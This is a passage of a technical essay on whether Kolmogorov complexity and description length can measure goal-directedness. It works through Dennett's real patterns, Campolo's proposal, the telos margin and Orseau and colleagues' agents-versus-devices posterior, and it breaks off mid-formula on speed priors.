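# Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of goal-directedness

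## Background: description length, policies and goals

Goal-directedness is the property of acting so as to bring something about. People ascribe it to animals, each other and some machines, but mostly not to stones and planets. In theoretical computer science, the Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. The two concepts are linked by a difficulty in defining goal-directedness by behaviour alone.

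Any behaviour can be described as pursuing a goal unless something limits which goals count. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of describing a falling stone as "wanting to reach the ground", and objects that this doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola rather than some other curve. The objection is fair for that goal, but we could instead say that the stone wants to follow exactly that parabola at exactly that speed, which leaves nothing about its path unexplained. If the stone had hovered, we could have said that it wanted to hover. One possible limit is to require that the goal have a short description, which might rule out contrived goals.

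Dennett himself describes the stances as ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance predicts it from the laws of physics and its physical make-up. Someone taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and wants. Between these is the design stance, which predicts a thing from what its designers meant it to do. According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), Dennett holds that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, but that how well the intentional stance predicts the system for a given observer is an objective matter.

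### Policies, utility functions and planners

At each time step t, a system takes an action a_t and then receives an observation o_t. The history h_t is the record of actions and observations up to and including step t. A policy, π, is a rule that gives the system's next action for each history, or a probability for each possible action if the rule involves chance. Even a stone has a policy in this sense, because the rule can give the same action for every history.

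A utility function, U, is the formal stand-in for a goal. In the version that Orseau and colleagues use, it assigns each history a score between 0 and 1, and what counts is the expected total of these scores over time, with later scores discounted:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,U(h_{t+k})\right],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1.$$

The expectation depends on the environment, the rule that determines which observation follows each action. A policy is optimal for U if no other policy has a higher value.

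A planner is a procedure that takes a goal and returns a policy. The ideal planner works out the value of every available action after every history and picks the best one, breaking ties at random. Orseau and colleagues mostly use a non-ideal planner that picks a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action the rest of the time, reasoning that real agents are only approximately rational.

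With these definitions the describer's trick with the stone becomes a construction that works for any system. Take any deterministic policy π and define

$$U_\pi(h_t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_t \text{ is the action that } \pi \text{ gives after } h_{t-1},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is the behaviour-copying goal. A system that follows π scores 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), which is the maximum because no step can score more than 1. Any departure from π loses the point for that step, and later steps cannot make up the loss. So in every environment, π is the only optimal policy for U_π. For the stone, U_π gives a point for each moment the stone is at the height given by Newton's laws.

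A cruder construction is the constant goal, which assigns every history the same score c. Every action after every history then has the value c/(1 − γ), so all actions tie and every policy is optimal. No observation of a system could therefore count against the claim that it pursues the constant goal. An ideal planner that receives the behaviour-copying goal U_π returns π exactly, so U_π predicts everything the system does, but only because that behaviour was written into it. The same planner picks its actions at random when it receives the constant goal, which therefore predicts no particular behaviour.

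### Kolmogorov complexity

Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin arrived at the central definition independently in the 1960s, while working on induction, information and randomness respectively. Fix a reference machine T, a universal computer that can simulate any other computer from a description of it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, and its conditional complexity when a string y comes for free, are

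$$K(x)=\min_p\{|p| : T(p)=x\},\qquad K(x\mid y)=\min_p\{|p| : T(p,y)=x\},$$

where |p| is the length of program p in bits.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) illustrates the idea by comparing one thousand 9s in a row with a random thousand-digit number. Both take the same space on the page, but a one-line loop prints the 9s, while a program for the random number has to contain the number. Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. Suppose that x repeats a long, patternless string y many times. Then K(x) is large, because any program for x must contain y, but K(x|y) is tiny, because the program only has to copy its input repeatedly.

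Programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that no valid program is a prefix of another, so the machine can tell where each one ends without an end marker. This makes programs slightly longer, but the link between complexity and probability depends on it. K also applies to functions. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) defines the complexity of a function as the length of the shortest program that computes it. A policy is a function from histories to actions, so a computable policy has a complexity too.

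Few strings have short descriptions, because there are few short programs. At most 2^m strings can have programs of m bits or fewer, so at most one in 1,024 strings of a given length has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself.

Complexities also add up in an orderly way. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves the chain rule

$$K(x,y)=K(x)+K(y\mid x^{*})+O(1),$$

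in which x* is the shortest program for x and O(1) stands for an error that stays below a fixed bound whatever x and y are. To describe a pair as briefly as possible, one can describe one member and then add whatever the other still requires.

### How much the reference machine matters

A program that is short in one language may be long in another, so K would mean little if a change of machine could alter it without limit. The invariance theorem provides the limit. For any two universal machines T₁ and T₂ there is a constant c such that

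$$|K_{T_1}(x)-K_{T_2}(x)|\le c\quad\text{for every string } x.$$

The proof uses compilers, and Grünwald and Vitányi illustrate it with LISP and Java. Putting a Java-to-LISP compiler, written in LISP, in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program for x. The LISP complexity of x therefore exceeds its Java complexity by at most the length of the compiler. A LISP-to-Java compiler, written in Java, gives the reverse bound. The compilers' lengths don't depend on x, so one constant bounds the difference for all strings, and the same constant works for conditional complexity.

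But the theorem does not limit the size of c. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) notes that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice. This matters most for short strings, where the constant may outweigh the complexity being measured. For any string, however intricate, one can even build a universal machine on which its complexity is 1. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* replies that such a machine is absurdly biased and that one should use "natural" machines, between which short compilers exist. However, it offers no rigorous definition of "natural" and admits that the search for the most natural machine is circular. A claim that one description is five bits shorter than another therefore means little without a fixed machine, but a gap that keeps growing as the data grow will eventually exceed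 any constant.

### Why no program computes K

We cannot find K(x) simply by running programs in order of length until one prints x, because some of the shorter programs never halt and no general test can identify them in advance.

Bédard proves that every other method fails too. Suppose that some program M computes K. A second program could then use M to go through all strings in order until it finds a string z with K(z) > B, and print z. This second program consists of M, a few fixed instructions and the number B, which takes only about 2 log B bits to write down (logarithms here are to base 2). If M and the instructions take 10,000 bits and B is 11,000, the whole program is about 10,028 bits long. But if M is correct, no program of 11,000 bits or fewer can print z. This is a contradiction, so M cannot exist. The argument is related to the Berry paradox, which concerns "the smallest number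 that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", a phrase that itself describes the number in nineteen syllables.

K(x) can still be approximated from above. Any program that prints x shows that K(x) is no greater than that program's length, and a longer search may turn up a shorter one. But Chaitin showed that a formal system can prove lower bounds, statements of the form "K(x) > k", only up to a value of k roughly equal to the complexity of its axioms. Bédard gives the example of set theory. If its standard axioms had a complexity of 5,000 bits, they could not prove that any particular string has a complexity above 5,000, even though most 6,000-bit strings do. One can therefore show that a behaviour has a short description by exhibiting one, but it is generally impossible to show that it has none unless one restricts the programs under consideration. This matters for any definition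 that requires the absence of a short program.

### Probability as code length

Description length and probability are nearly the same quantity on two scales. Bédard's example is a race between eight horses, whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the last four, 1/64. Reporting the winner in binary takes three bits a race if the horses are simply numbered. The average falls to two bits if the favourite gets a codeword of one bit, the next three horses get two, three and four bits, and the last four get six bits each. The length of each codeword is −log P, where P is the horse's chance of winning.

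The general reason is Kraft's inequality. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another. Each codeword of length l corresponds to the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansions begin with it, and this interval has width 2^−l. The intervals don't overlap, so their widths sum to at most 1. Conversely, for any list of lengths that meets this condition, there is a prefix code with those lengths. So every probability distribution P yields a code with lengths −log P, rounded up to whole bits, and apart from the rounding, no other lengths give a shorter average message. Every prefix code also yields weights 2^−l that behave like probabilities. Saying that a hypothesis takes 20 bits to describe is therefore equivalent to saying that it has a prior probability of 2^−20, about one in a million.

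Now let the codewords be programs. Self-delimiting programs form a prefix code, so one can give each program p the weight 2^−|p| and add up the weights of all the programs that print x:

$$m(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,T(p)=x}2^{-|p|}.$$

The Solomonoff prior m(x) is the probability that the reference machine prints x and halts when coin flips determine the bits of its program. Solomonoff's original version did not require programs to be self-delimiting, so its sum over programs was infinite. With that requirement, the weights of all strings sum to at most 1. By the coding theorem, K(x) = −log m(x) + O(1). Infinitely many longer programs also print x, but together they raise m(x) above 2^−K(x) by at most a constant factor.

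Prediction uses a variant, M(x), which sums over the programs whose output begins with x. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the probability that the next bit is b as M(xb)/M(x). Each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's initial weight, so a hypothesis that needs ten more bits than its rival must make the data 1,024 times as probable to reach the same weight. This preference for short programs causes only limited error when the true program is long. The error at each step is one minus the probability the predictor gave to the correct next symbol. In a deterministic world, these errors sum to at most ln(1/w), where w is the true hypothesis's prior weight. For a true program of 1,000 bits, that bound is about 693, however long the sequence is.

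### A maze with stipulated costs

For example, a system in a maze of 10,000 cells can move up, down, left or right in each cell. A policy assigns one move to each cell. The layout of the maze, D, is given, so all description lengths are conditional on D, written K(x|D). The lengths in this example are assumed round numbers for one fixed reference machine.

| What the description contains | Cost in bits, given D | Basis |
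|---|---|---|
| A lookup table that lists the move for every cell | 20,000 | 2 bits for a choice among four moves, times 10,000 cells |
| The name of a target cell | 14 | 13 bits distinguish only 8,192 cells |
| A planner that finds a shortest path from any cell to a target | 1,000 | stipulated program length |
| The policy "always go up" | about 20 | stipulated program length |

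## The view that a goal is a short description of behaviour

In the maze of 10,000 cells, a target and a planner together take 1,014 bits to write down, while a list of every move takes 20,000. By one definition, a system has a goal to the extent that naming the goal gives a much shorter account of what it does than listing its actions would. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which defends a different definition, summarises this one as the claim that an agent is a system whose behaviour compresses with respect to an objective function.

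The view fits many ordinary judgements. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. This neural network plays at a high level without searching through future positions. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of seemingly arbitrary weights, but "it wants to win at the game of go" is nine words long. A thermostat is a borderline case. "Start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short, which may be why people disagree about whether a thermostat has a goal.

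### Dennett's real patterns

The link between goals and compression is older than the AI literature. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used pictures made of dots to examine whether beliefs are real. Each picture, or frame, has ten rows of ninety dots. Every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the frame contains five black bars. He added random noise to the printing, slightly in one frame and so heavily in another that no bars are visible.

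Suppose someone has to send an exact copy of a frame. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits and works for any frame. The sender could instead state the rule for the bars and then list the exceptions. Dennett doesn't calculate how long such messages would be, but we can estimate it. Say the rule takes 50 bits. If 9 dots are wrong, specifying which ones takes about 70 bits, so the message is about 120 bits long. With 90 wrong dots it is about 470 bits, and with 225 it is about 775. With 450 wrong dots, half of the frame, it is about 945 bits, which is longer than sending the frame dot by dot.

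Dennett borrows Gregory Chaitin's definition of a random series as one with no description shorter than the series itself. A pattern is then real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Dennett also considers a way to cheat, which is to name the six frames A to F and send a single letter. The message is short only because the system has just six names. A general system needs names for all 2^900 possible frames, and some of those names must be 900 bits long. The behaviour-copying goal cheats in much the same way, since it is in effect a name for a policy, and a system of names for all policies is no shorter than the policies themselves.

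On this account, beliefs and desires are patterns in what people do. If you throw a brick at someone, you can predict, without tracing any photons or neurotransmitters, that they will duck. Dennett's most elaborate example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. The grid can contain a universal computer, and therefore a chess player, though it would be enormous (one estimate for a self-reproducing machine that contains such a computer is 10^13 cells). An observer who recognises the chess player can predict its next output by working out a good move instead of calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of generations, a compression that Dennett calls "stupendous".

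However, describing the pattern as a chess player saves the observer computation rather than bits. The rule of Life fits in a few lines, so given the starting grid, a very short program can output every later grid without error. The chess description is less reliable, since the player may blunder and stray debris may break the machine. Kolmogorov complexity does not count running time, so by that measure the intentional stance gains almost nothing here. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) also objects to Dennett's treatment of high-level models as compressed versions of fine-grained data, arguing that it fits poorly with how data scientists work.

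Dennett's criterion also doesn't pick out one pattern as the right one. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule and expects many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so his rule is longer but makes fewer errors. Both get rich. If they had to transmit exact copies, we could add up the length of each rule and its exceptions and choose the shorter total. But people often don't need exact copies, and then the choice depends on how much errors matter and how much work the predictions take. Dennett thinks that two interpretations of one person could likewise both predict her well over the long run and still disagree about crucial decisions, with no deeper fact to settle which beliefs are really hers. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured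 objectively.

A theory of goals needs something more specific than patterns, because the bars are a real pattern and nobody thinks the frame has the goal of being striped.

### Policies that stay short as the environment grows

Campolo (2020), in *Goals and short descriptions*, makes the proposal more specific by requiring that the short description contain a reward function. Campolo starts from an example in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in which two programs play tic-tac-toe identically. One uses minimax, which works out where each move leads if the opponent always makes the best reply. The other looks up every position in a giant table. Shah's intuition is that the minimax program is more goal-driven. Campolo notes that it would still win if the winning conditions changed, whereas the table would not.

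Campolo looks for a difference in description length. Let O be the set of possible observations and D the data about the environment, such as the layout of a maze. A deterministic policy is then a string with one action for each observation. Most such strings have no pattern, so a generic lookup table has a complexity K(π|D) close to the number of observations, or twice that number if each entry is a choice among four moves. But suppose that the policy has the form

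$$\pi = RL(p(D)),$$

where p is a program that reads D and returns a reward function, and RL is a reinforcement learning procedure, which turns rewards into a policy and so acts as a planner. A program for π can consist of RL and p joined together, which gives

$$K(\pi\mid D)\le K(p)+K(RL)+O(1).$$

Nothing on the right-hand side has to grow with the environment. In Campolo's example, every square of a maze has the same small penalty except the exit, which has a reward of 1. Since p only has to find the exit in D, the same p works for a larger maze. If the target is an arbitrary cell that D doesn't mark, its name gets longer as the maze grows, but very slowly. With the planner still at 1,000 bits, the lengths are as follows.

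| Cells in the maze | Lookup table, in bits | Target and planner, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 1,007 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 1,014 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,020 |

In the smallest maze the lookup table is shorter, and the planner becomes shorter only at about 500 cells. Campolo accordingly expects the effect "especially in large environments". A claim about growth also holds if the reference machine changes, since that would shift the planner's length by a constant. But the reward function must be simple, because one that assigns patternless values to all the cells is about as long as the table.

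Kolmogorov complexity is a property of the policy, whatever program implements it. Shah's two players have the same policy, so K(π|D) is the same for both. Unlike a generic table, the table that plays perfect tic-tac-toe can be generated by a short minimax program. To separate the players, one has to compare their designs across many games, and Campolo does introduce a function that takes an environment and returns a policy for it. Minimax extends to a bigger board without a longer program, while the table needs a new entry for every new position. But this comparison separates the players by how they would act in other games, since their behaviour in this one is identical.

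Description length also has little to do with how hard a system pursues its goal. Campolo compares an ordinary optimiser with a quantilizer, which ranks the options the same way but picks at random from the top fraction. This change makes the description only negligibly longer. Campolo interprets the two as having more or less the same goal, with the quantilizer less directed towards it.

Short descriptions are also fragile. Campolo likens p to a compressor, which extracts the goal from the data, and RL to a decompressor, which expands the goal into a full policy. Changing one entry in the lookup table alters one move, but changing one bit of the target's 14-bit name sends the system towards a different cell, which may alter its moves throughout the maze. Campolo worries that a small mistake in specifying a powerful AI system's goal could similarly lead to behaviour arbitrarily far from what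 its designers wanted.

### Objections and replies

The discussion below Campolo's post includes a draft entry for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research. According to the entry, low complexity is one aspect of goal-directedness but is not sufficient for it. A policy that always takes action A is extremely simple, yet it doesn't seem to be aiming at anything. In the maze, "always go up" takes about 20 bits to describe, a fiftieth of the number needed for the target-seeking policy. If shortness alone measured goal-directedness, "always go up" would be the most goal-directed policy in the maze, even though it only moves the system up to the nearest wall and keeps it there.

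Campolo agrees that this policy is not goal-directed, mainly because the system does nothing to ensure that it can keep taking action A if something goes wrong. Even if A is called its goal, the system does not pursue it robustly. Another commenter suggests that the problem is locality, since the supposed goal concerns only the system's own output and perhaps a goal should concern the world. Campolo finds locality useful for drawing the distinction but doubts that goals as short descriptions have to be about the world. Shah considers a similar case and denies that "pick actions that start with the letter A" should count as a goal.

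Both replies seem right about the example, but neither uses description length. Robustness depends on what a system does when circumstances change, and locality depends on what the goal refers to. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) takes the opposite position to Campolo's and holds that nothing whose behaviour fits a short formula is an agent, which would exclude both the target-seeker and "always go up".

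*Discovering Agents* raises two further objections to compression. If a system makes a single yes-or-no decision, its policy is one bit long, so no goal could shorten it, even if the system makes that decision for a purpose. Compression also depends only on what a system actually does, not on what it would do if its actions had different effects.

Another commenter on Campolo's post asks which description we should measure. A chess system might have a core network of a billion parameters, which takes a billion bytes to store. The code that trained it might take 50,000 bytes, and the code that checks for checkmate, which serves as the goal, might take 100. Is the complexity of the player 100 bytes, 50,000 or a billion?

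The K of the trained network's policy is by definition at most about 50,000, because a program can run the training code to produce the network and then use the network to play, provided that the code also fixes any random choices made in training. Running time does not affect K, even if the program takes a year. The 100 bytes only describe what winning is. The commenter, who had been thinking of the algorithms that run while the system plays, accepts this and withdraws the objection. Campolo also points out that minimax is probably the simplest agent that wins at chess given the rules. That is true of perfect play, but a trained network makes mistakes, and a program for its exact policy has to reproduce them.

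AlphaGo's list of weights is enormous compared with its goal, but the list is only one description of the network's behaviour, and probably a very wasteful one. In the chess case, the gap in description length between goal and behaviour shrinks from nearly a billion bytes to 49,900, all of which describe the procedure that turns the goal into the behaviour.

### The telos margin

One way to deal with "always go up" is to ask how much a goal shortens the description of a behaviour, rather than whether the behaviour has a short description. Plinthist, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, proposes this in *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*. The title refers to a common remark that humans execute adaptations and do not optimise utility. An adaptation executor can always be described as a utility maximiser too, because a behaviour-copying goal fits any behaviour. Plinthist suggests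 that the difference lies in how efficient that description is.

The agent and its environment are both programs, which take turns sending each other signals and remember everything so far. The environment is unknown to the agent. A policy therefore counts as optimal for U if it has the highest expected utility when we weight the possible environments by the Solomonoff prior and update on the history. The telos margin is

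$$T(\pi)=K(\pi)+C-\min_{U}\,\bigl[K(U)+S(\pi\mid U)\bigr],$$

where the minimum is over utility functions for which π is optimal. The last term is the specification complexity,

$$S(\pi\mid U)=-\log\frac{m(\pi)}{\sum_{\pi'}m(\pi')},$$

where the sum is over all policies π′ that are optimal for U, and m is the Solomonoff prior's weight for a policy. It is the number of bits needed to single out the behaviour from everything else that would serve the goal equally well.

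The constant C is the number of bits needed to turn a program for π into a program for the behaviour-copying goal U_π. Since π is the only optimal policy for U_π, singling it out takes no further bits. The quantity in brackets is therefore at most K(π) + C, so the margin is never negative.

The constant goal takes only a few bits to write down, but it doesn't shorten the description of a policy. Every policy is optimal for it, so singling out π takes about as many bits as describing π from scratch, and S equals K(π) to within a constant. A patternless policy in the maze still takes about 20,000 bits to describe using this goal.

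S also handles partial ties. Suppose that in 3,000 of the cells, two moves lead to the target equally quickly. Then 2^3,000 policies always take a shortest path. A system that settles the ties by a simple rule, such as preferring to go up, takes only a few more bits to describe than the goal and planner. One that settles them without a pattern takes about 3,000 more bits, and S does not attribute those choices to the goal of reaching the target.

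Plinthist expects a machine that maximises paperclip production to have a huge margin, because its behaviour would be very complex and its goal very simple. A pocket calculator would have almost none, since "give the right answer to the input" is just a description of what it does. Humans would be somewhere in between. These are intuitions, and the post doesn't calculate any of these margins.

### Why the gap cannot grow

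Suppose that the planner is an ordinary program that takes a utility function U and a prior ζ, which represents the system's beliefs about its environment, and returns the policy π. Join the planner to the shortest programs for U and ζ. Since programs are self-delimiting, the result is itself a program for π. Hence

$$K(\pi)\le K(U)+K(\zeta)+c_1,$$

where c₁ is roughly the length of the planner. In the other direction, a program for π plus a few instructions for awarding points gives a program for the behaviour-copying goal:

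$$K(U_\pi)\le K(\pi)+c_2.$$

Now let U be the simplest goal for which the planner returns π. It is no more complex than U_π, so

$$-c_2\le K(\pi)-K(U)\le K(\zeta)+c_1.$$

For a fixed planner and prior, the complexity of the behaviour can therefore exceed that of the goal by at most a fixed number of bits. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has pointed out this difficulty. Her own definition avoids it by comparing a policy with other policies that achieve the goal equally well.

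The sum has to include the complexity of the prior, K(ζ), because beliefs can encode a policy as easily as goals can. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) proves that one can always attribute to a system the belief that it will fail at its goal unless it acts exactly as it does. If we left out K(ζ), we could therefore give any behaviour a short description by calling it optimal for a very simple goal. But such a belief contains the whole policy, so once we count K(ζ), the description is no shorter than that of the policy itself. The paper acknowledges that it has no way to say which of the possible attributions is better, and description length is meant to provide one.

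In the maze, the layout is given, and beliefs about it add no bits. K(π|D) is the length of the shortest description of the behaviour, and the target and planner together already describe it in 1,014 bits. The behaviour is therefore at most 1,000 bits more complex than the 14-bit name of the target, so the goal does not save the 19,986 bits that a comparison with the 20,000-bit table suggests. The same bound holds in a maze of a million cells, where the table takes two million bits. A description of the mechanism can include a planner, so it never has to be much longer than a description of the goal. Since each extra bit halves the prior probability, the bound also limits how far simplicity alone can favour an agent over a mechanism.

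Campolo's contrast still holds: the target-seeking policy is far less complex than a patternless table, and the difference grows with the size of the maze. But plain K doesn't give a growing difference between the target-seeking policy and other short programs. We can therefore use it to distinguish ordered behaviour from disordered behaviour, but not to determine whether ordered behaviour is directed at a goal.

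The telos margin avoids the upper bound only because it defines optimality by expected utility under the Solomonoff prior, which no program can compute. No program can therefore serve as the planner in the first inequality. But the agents that Plinthist wants to measure are computable. For one of them to have a large margin, its shortest program must be long, and it must be exactly optimal for a simple goal by a standard that no program can apply in general.

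Such agents may exist. If a task ends after a fixed number of steps, the optimal moves form a finite table, which some program can print. But nobody appears to have given an example of a computable agent with a large margin. Proving that an agent has a large margin would require a lower bound on K(π), and Chaitin's theorem rules out proofs of such bounds much above the complexity of the axioms.

A realistic paperclip maximiser would probably fail the test anyway. It would have to approximate the ideal calculation, so it would sometimes choose a slightly worse action. It would then not be optimal for making paperclips, and the definition would exclude that goal from the minimum. The simplest remaining goal might be little simpler than the behaviour-copying one, leaving a margin near zero. This seems wrong, since a system can pursue a goal without being perfect at it.

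Allowing for mistakes also creates problems. *Goal-directedness*, a post on explaining the behaviour of imperfect agents, considers a wasp that drowns in a sugar-water trap. "It wants sugar" is a reasonable explanation, but "it wants to end up in the trap" scores better on most plausible combinations of accuracy, explanatory power and complexity. The more a score rewards matching the outcome, the more it favours explanations that treat the wasp's mistake as its goal.

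*Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* tries to avoid the demand for perfection by combining several measures. It defines a goal as a function that gives a set of target states for each environment, and requires this function to be less complex than the system's policy. This requirement is meant to exclude goals that simulate the policy and list the states where it ends up. The paper then scores each goal on its complexity, how often the system reaches it across environments, how quickly the system does so compared with an optimal policy, and how well the goal predicts the system's actions. The prediction score compares the system with a policy that has learned to be decent at the goal but need not be optimal.

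In the comments, a critic objects that these formulas are arbitrary proxies for intuitions. For example, adding a constant to every action's value changes the prediction score, even though it changes no preferences. The author later agreed with the criticism. The complexity condition has a weakness too, since a different reference machine could reverse the order of two complexities that are close.

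### How complex a goal is

The complexity of a goal, K(U), is separate from the goal-directedness of the system that pursues it. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) include goal complexity as one of four properties of AI agents, alongside autonomy, efficacy and generality. The lowest of their six levels of goal complexity is for systems with no goal, and the next is for systems that can pursue a single goal fairly directly. Higher levels are for systems that can break a goal into subgoals and balance them against each other, and the highest is for systems that can generate their own goals without limit. They suggest Kolmogorov complexity as one possible measure, which here is the length of the shortest description of a goal and the conditions for achieving it.

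A system can score high on goal-directedness and low on goal complexity, or the reverse. Winning at Go is a simple goal in this sense because the rules are short, yet a strong Go program is a very clear case of goal-directedness. The behaviour-copying goal for a patternless policy in the maze takes about 20,000 bits to describe, far more than any target cell, but attributing that goal to the system adds nothing to a list of its moves.

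Kolmogorov complexity is also an odd fit for much of what the scale is meant to capture. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use their own maze example, in which a goal becomes more complex as the route gets longer and involves more choices. This is closer to how hard the goal is to achieve than to how long it takes to describe. Given the layout, naming a target takes 14 bits whether it is three steps away or three thousand. Their other suggested measures, such as the length of the plan or the computing resources needed, would differ between the two cases. Kolmogorov complexity fits their idea better when a goal has several objectives or side conditions, such as achieving X without letting Y happen, because each condition usually adds to the description.

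They also associate the bottom level, where there is no goal, with minimal algorithmic information, reasoning that there is no purposeful pattern to encode. This is reasonable if it refers to the description of the goal, which is empty. But behaviour without a goal can still need a long description. A patternless lookup table and "always go up" both lack a purpose, yet the table takes about 20,000 bits to describe and "always go up" takes 20.

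## Weighing agent against mechanism by Bayes' rule

A probabilistic comparison handles mistakes better than the telos margin does. If we assume that a system with a given goal is likely, but not certain, to take the best action, a mistake is evidence against that goal but doesn't rule it out. We can then compare how well goals and mechanisms predict what the system does, and use description length only to set their prior probabilities.

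Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, uses Bayes' rule to attribute preferences to physical objects. The world in this case is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells like the Game of Life, and an object is a pattern s of cell states at some moment. The probability that the object has the utility function u is

$$P(u\mid s)=\frac{P(s\mid u)\,P(u)}{P(s)}.$$

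Nothing in the grid has intentions, so Oesterheld treats u as the goal of a hypothetical entity that chose the pattern s. P(s|u) is the probability that a roughly rational entity trying to maximise u would choose s, and P(u) can be taken from the Solomonoff prior.

The formula penalizes goals that almost any object would serve. Entropy increases around most objects, for example, so someone who wanted more entropy would have little reason to choose this one. Their probability of choosing s is low because it is spread across all the equally good patterns. However, the formula compares only utility functions. Oesterheld expects most of the probability for a meaningless object to go to constant utility functions, and there is no competing hypothesis that the object is simply a mechanism.

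### Two mixtures and a posterior

Orseau and colleagues call a system a device if we describe it directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by the function it optimises. They then ask which kind of description gives the observed behaviour a higher probability.

Let a be the sequence of actions that an observer has seen and o the sequence of observations that the system received. Each device d gives a probability d(a|o) to those actions, and each utility function u gives them a probability π_u(a|o) by way of a planner. The two mixtures are weighted averages of these probabilities:

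$$M_d=\sum_d w_d\,d(a\mid o),\qquad M_g=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(a\mid o).$$

The weights are the prior probabilities of the individual devices and goals. The observer doesn't have to find the right device in advance, because using the mixture takes at most ℓ bits more than using a device of weight 2^−ℓ known from the start, however long the observer watches.

For agents, the probabilities come from the planner that errs at a rate of ε. If A* is the set of best actions at a step, then

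$$\pi_{u,\varepsilon}(a_t)=\begin{cases}(1-\varepsilon)/|A^*| & \text{if } a_t\in A^*,\\ \varepsilon/(|A|-|A^*|) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where A is the set of all actions. The observer doesn't know ε, so Orseau and colleagues average over all values from 0 to 1. If there are four actions and exactly one is best at each step, a run of T steps with k mistakes gets the probability

$$\pi_u=\frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{k}^{-1}\left(\frac13\right)^{k}.$$

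A perfect run of 20 steps has a probability of 1/21 under this formula. With two mistakes, the probability falls to about 1 in 36,000, but random guessing would produce the same run with a probability of only 1 in 4^20, or about one in a trillion. A goal can therefore still explain a run with a few mistakes far better than random guessing does.

Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures a prior probability of 1/2 each. The halves cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

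$$P(\text{agent}\mid a,o)=\frac{M_g}{M_d+M_g}.$$

"Agents and Devices" reports its results as −ln M_d and −ln M_g, the code lengths of the observed behavior under the device and agent hypotheses, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the two hypotheses start out equally likely and the agent code is n nats shorter, the odds are e^n to 1 that the system is an agent.

### The interpreter among the devices

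The experiment uses small sets of devices and goals, but the paper also discusses a universal version in which the devices are all computable rules. Each device d has the weight 2^−ℓ(d), where ℓ(d) is the length of its program. Each goal u can also have a Solomonoff weight, 2^−ℓ(u).

The difficulty is again that a mechanism can include a planner. Orseau and colleagues note that the computable rules include an interpreter for agents, which reads a program for u and then acts as an agent with that goal would. If the interpreter is c bits long, including the planner's model of the environment, then each agent is also a device of length c + ℓ(u). Orseau and colleagues don't work out what this does to the posterior, but it takes only two lines. If we keep just the interpreted agents in the device mixture and drop everything else, we get

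$$M_d\;\ge\;\sum_u 2^{-c-\ell(u)}\,\pi_u\;=\;2^{-c}M_g,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\text{agent}\mid a,o)\le\frac{1}{1+2^{-c}}.$$

For c = 20, the odds in favour of an agent cannot exceed 2^20, about a million to one, so the probability of an agent is at most about 0.999999.

That might not sound like much of a restriction, and with the 1,000-bit planner from the maze the cap would be closer still to 1. The real trouble is what the odds measure once they get near the cap. Suppose that no description of the behaviour is shorter than a goal plus a planner. As the observer sees more moves, the other devices predict badly and lose their influence, until interpreted agents make up nearly all of M_d. The odds then settle near 2^c. This number is the price of a planner, which the agent mixture gets for free and the device mixture doesn't. It would be the same for every system of this kind, and watching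 for another century wouldn't change it. On a reference machine with a built-in planning command, c might be 1, and then no system could be an agent with a probability above 2/3. (Behaviour-copying goals put a similar floor under the posterior, by the translation in the other direction.)

### Charging for computation

Treating Dennett's chess player in the Game of Life as an agent reduces the computation needed to predict it, but not the length of its description. The Solomonoff prior doesn't reflect this saving because it depends only on program length, whereas the speed prior also takes running time into account. Orseau and colleagues suggest using the speed prior for devices, so that a device that has to plan is penalized for the time planning takes.

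There are two versions, and the difference matters here. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, derived the original from a search procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, every program p of length up to i gets 2^(i−|p|) steps, so short programs get more time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, propose a second version and show how the two compare. If t(p, x) is the time that p takes to print x, then

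$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)\approx\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)},\qquad S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)},$$

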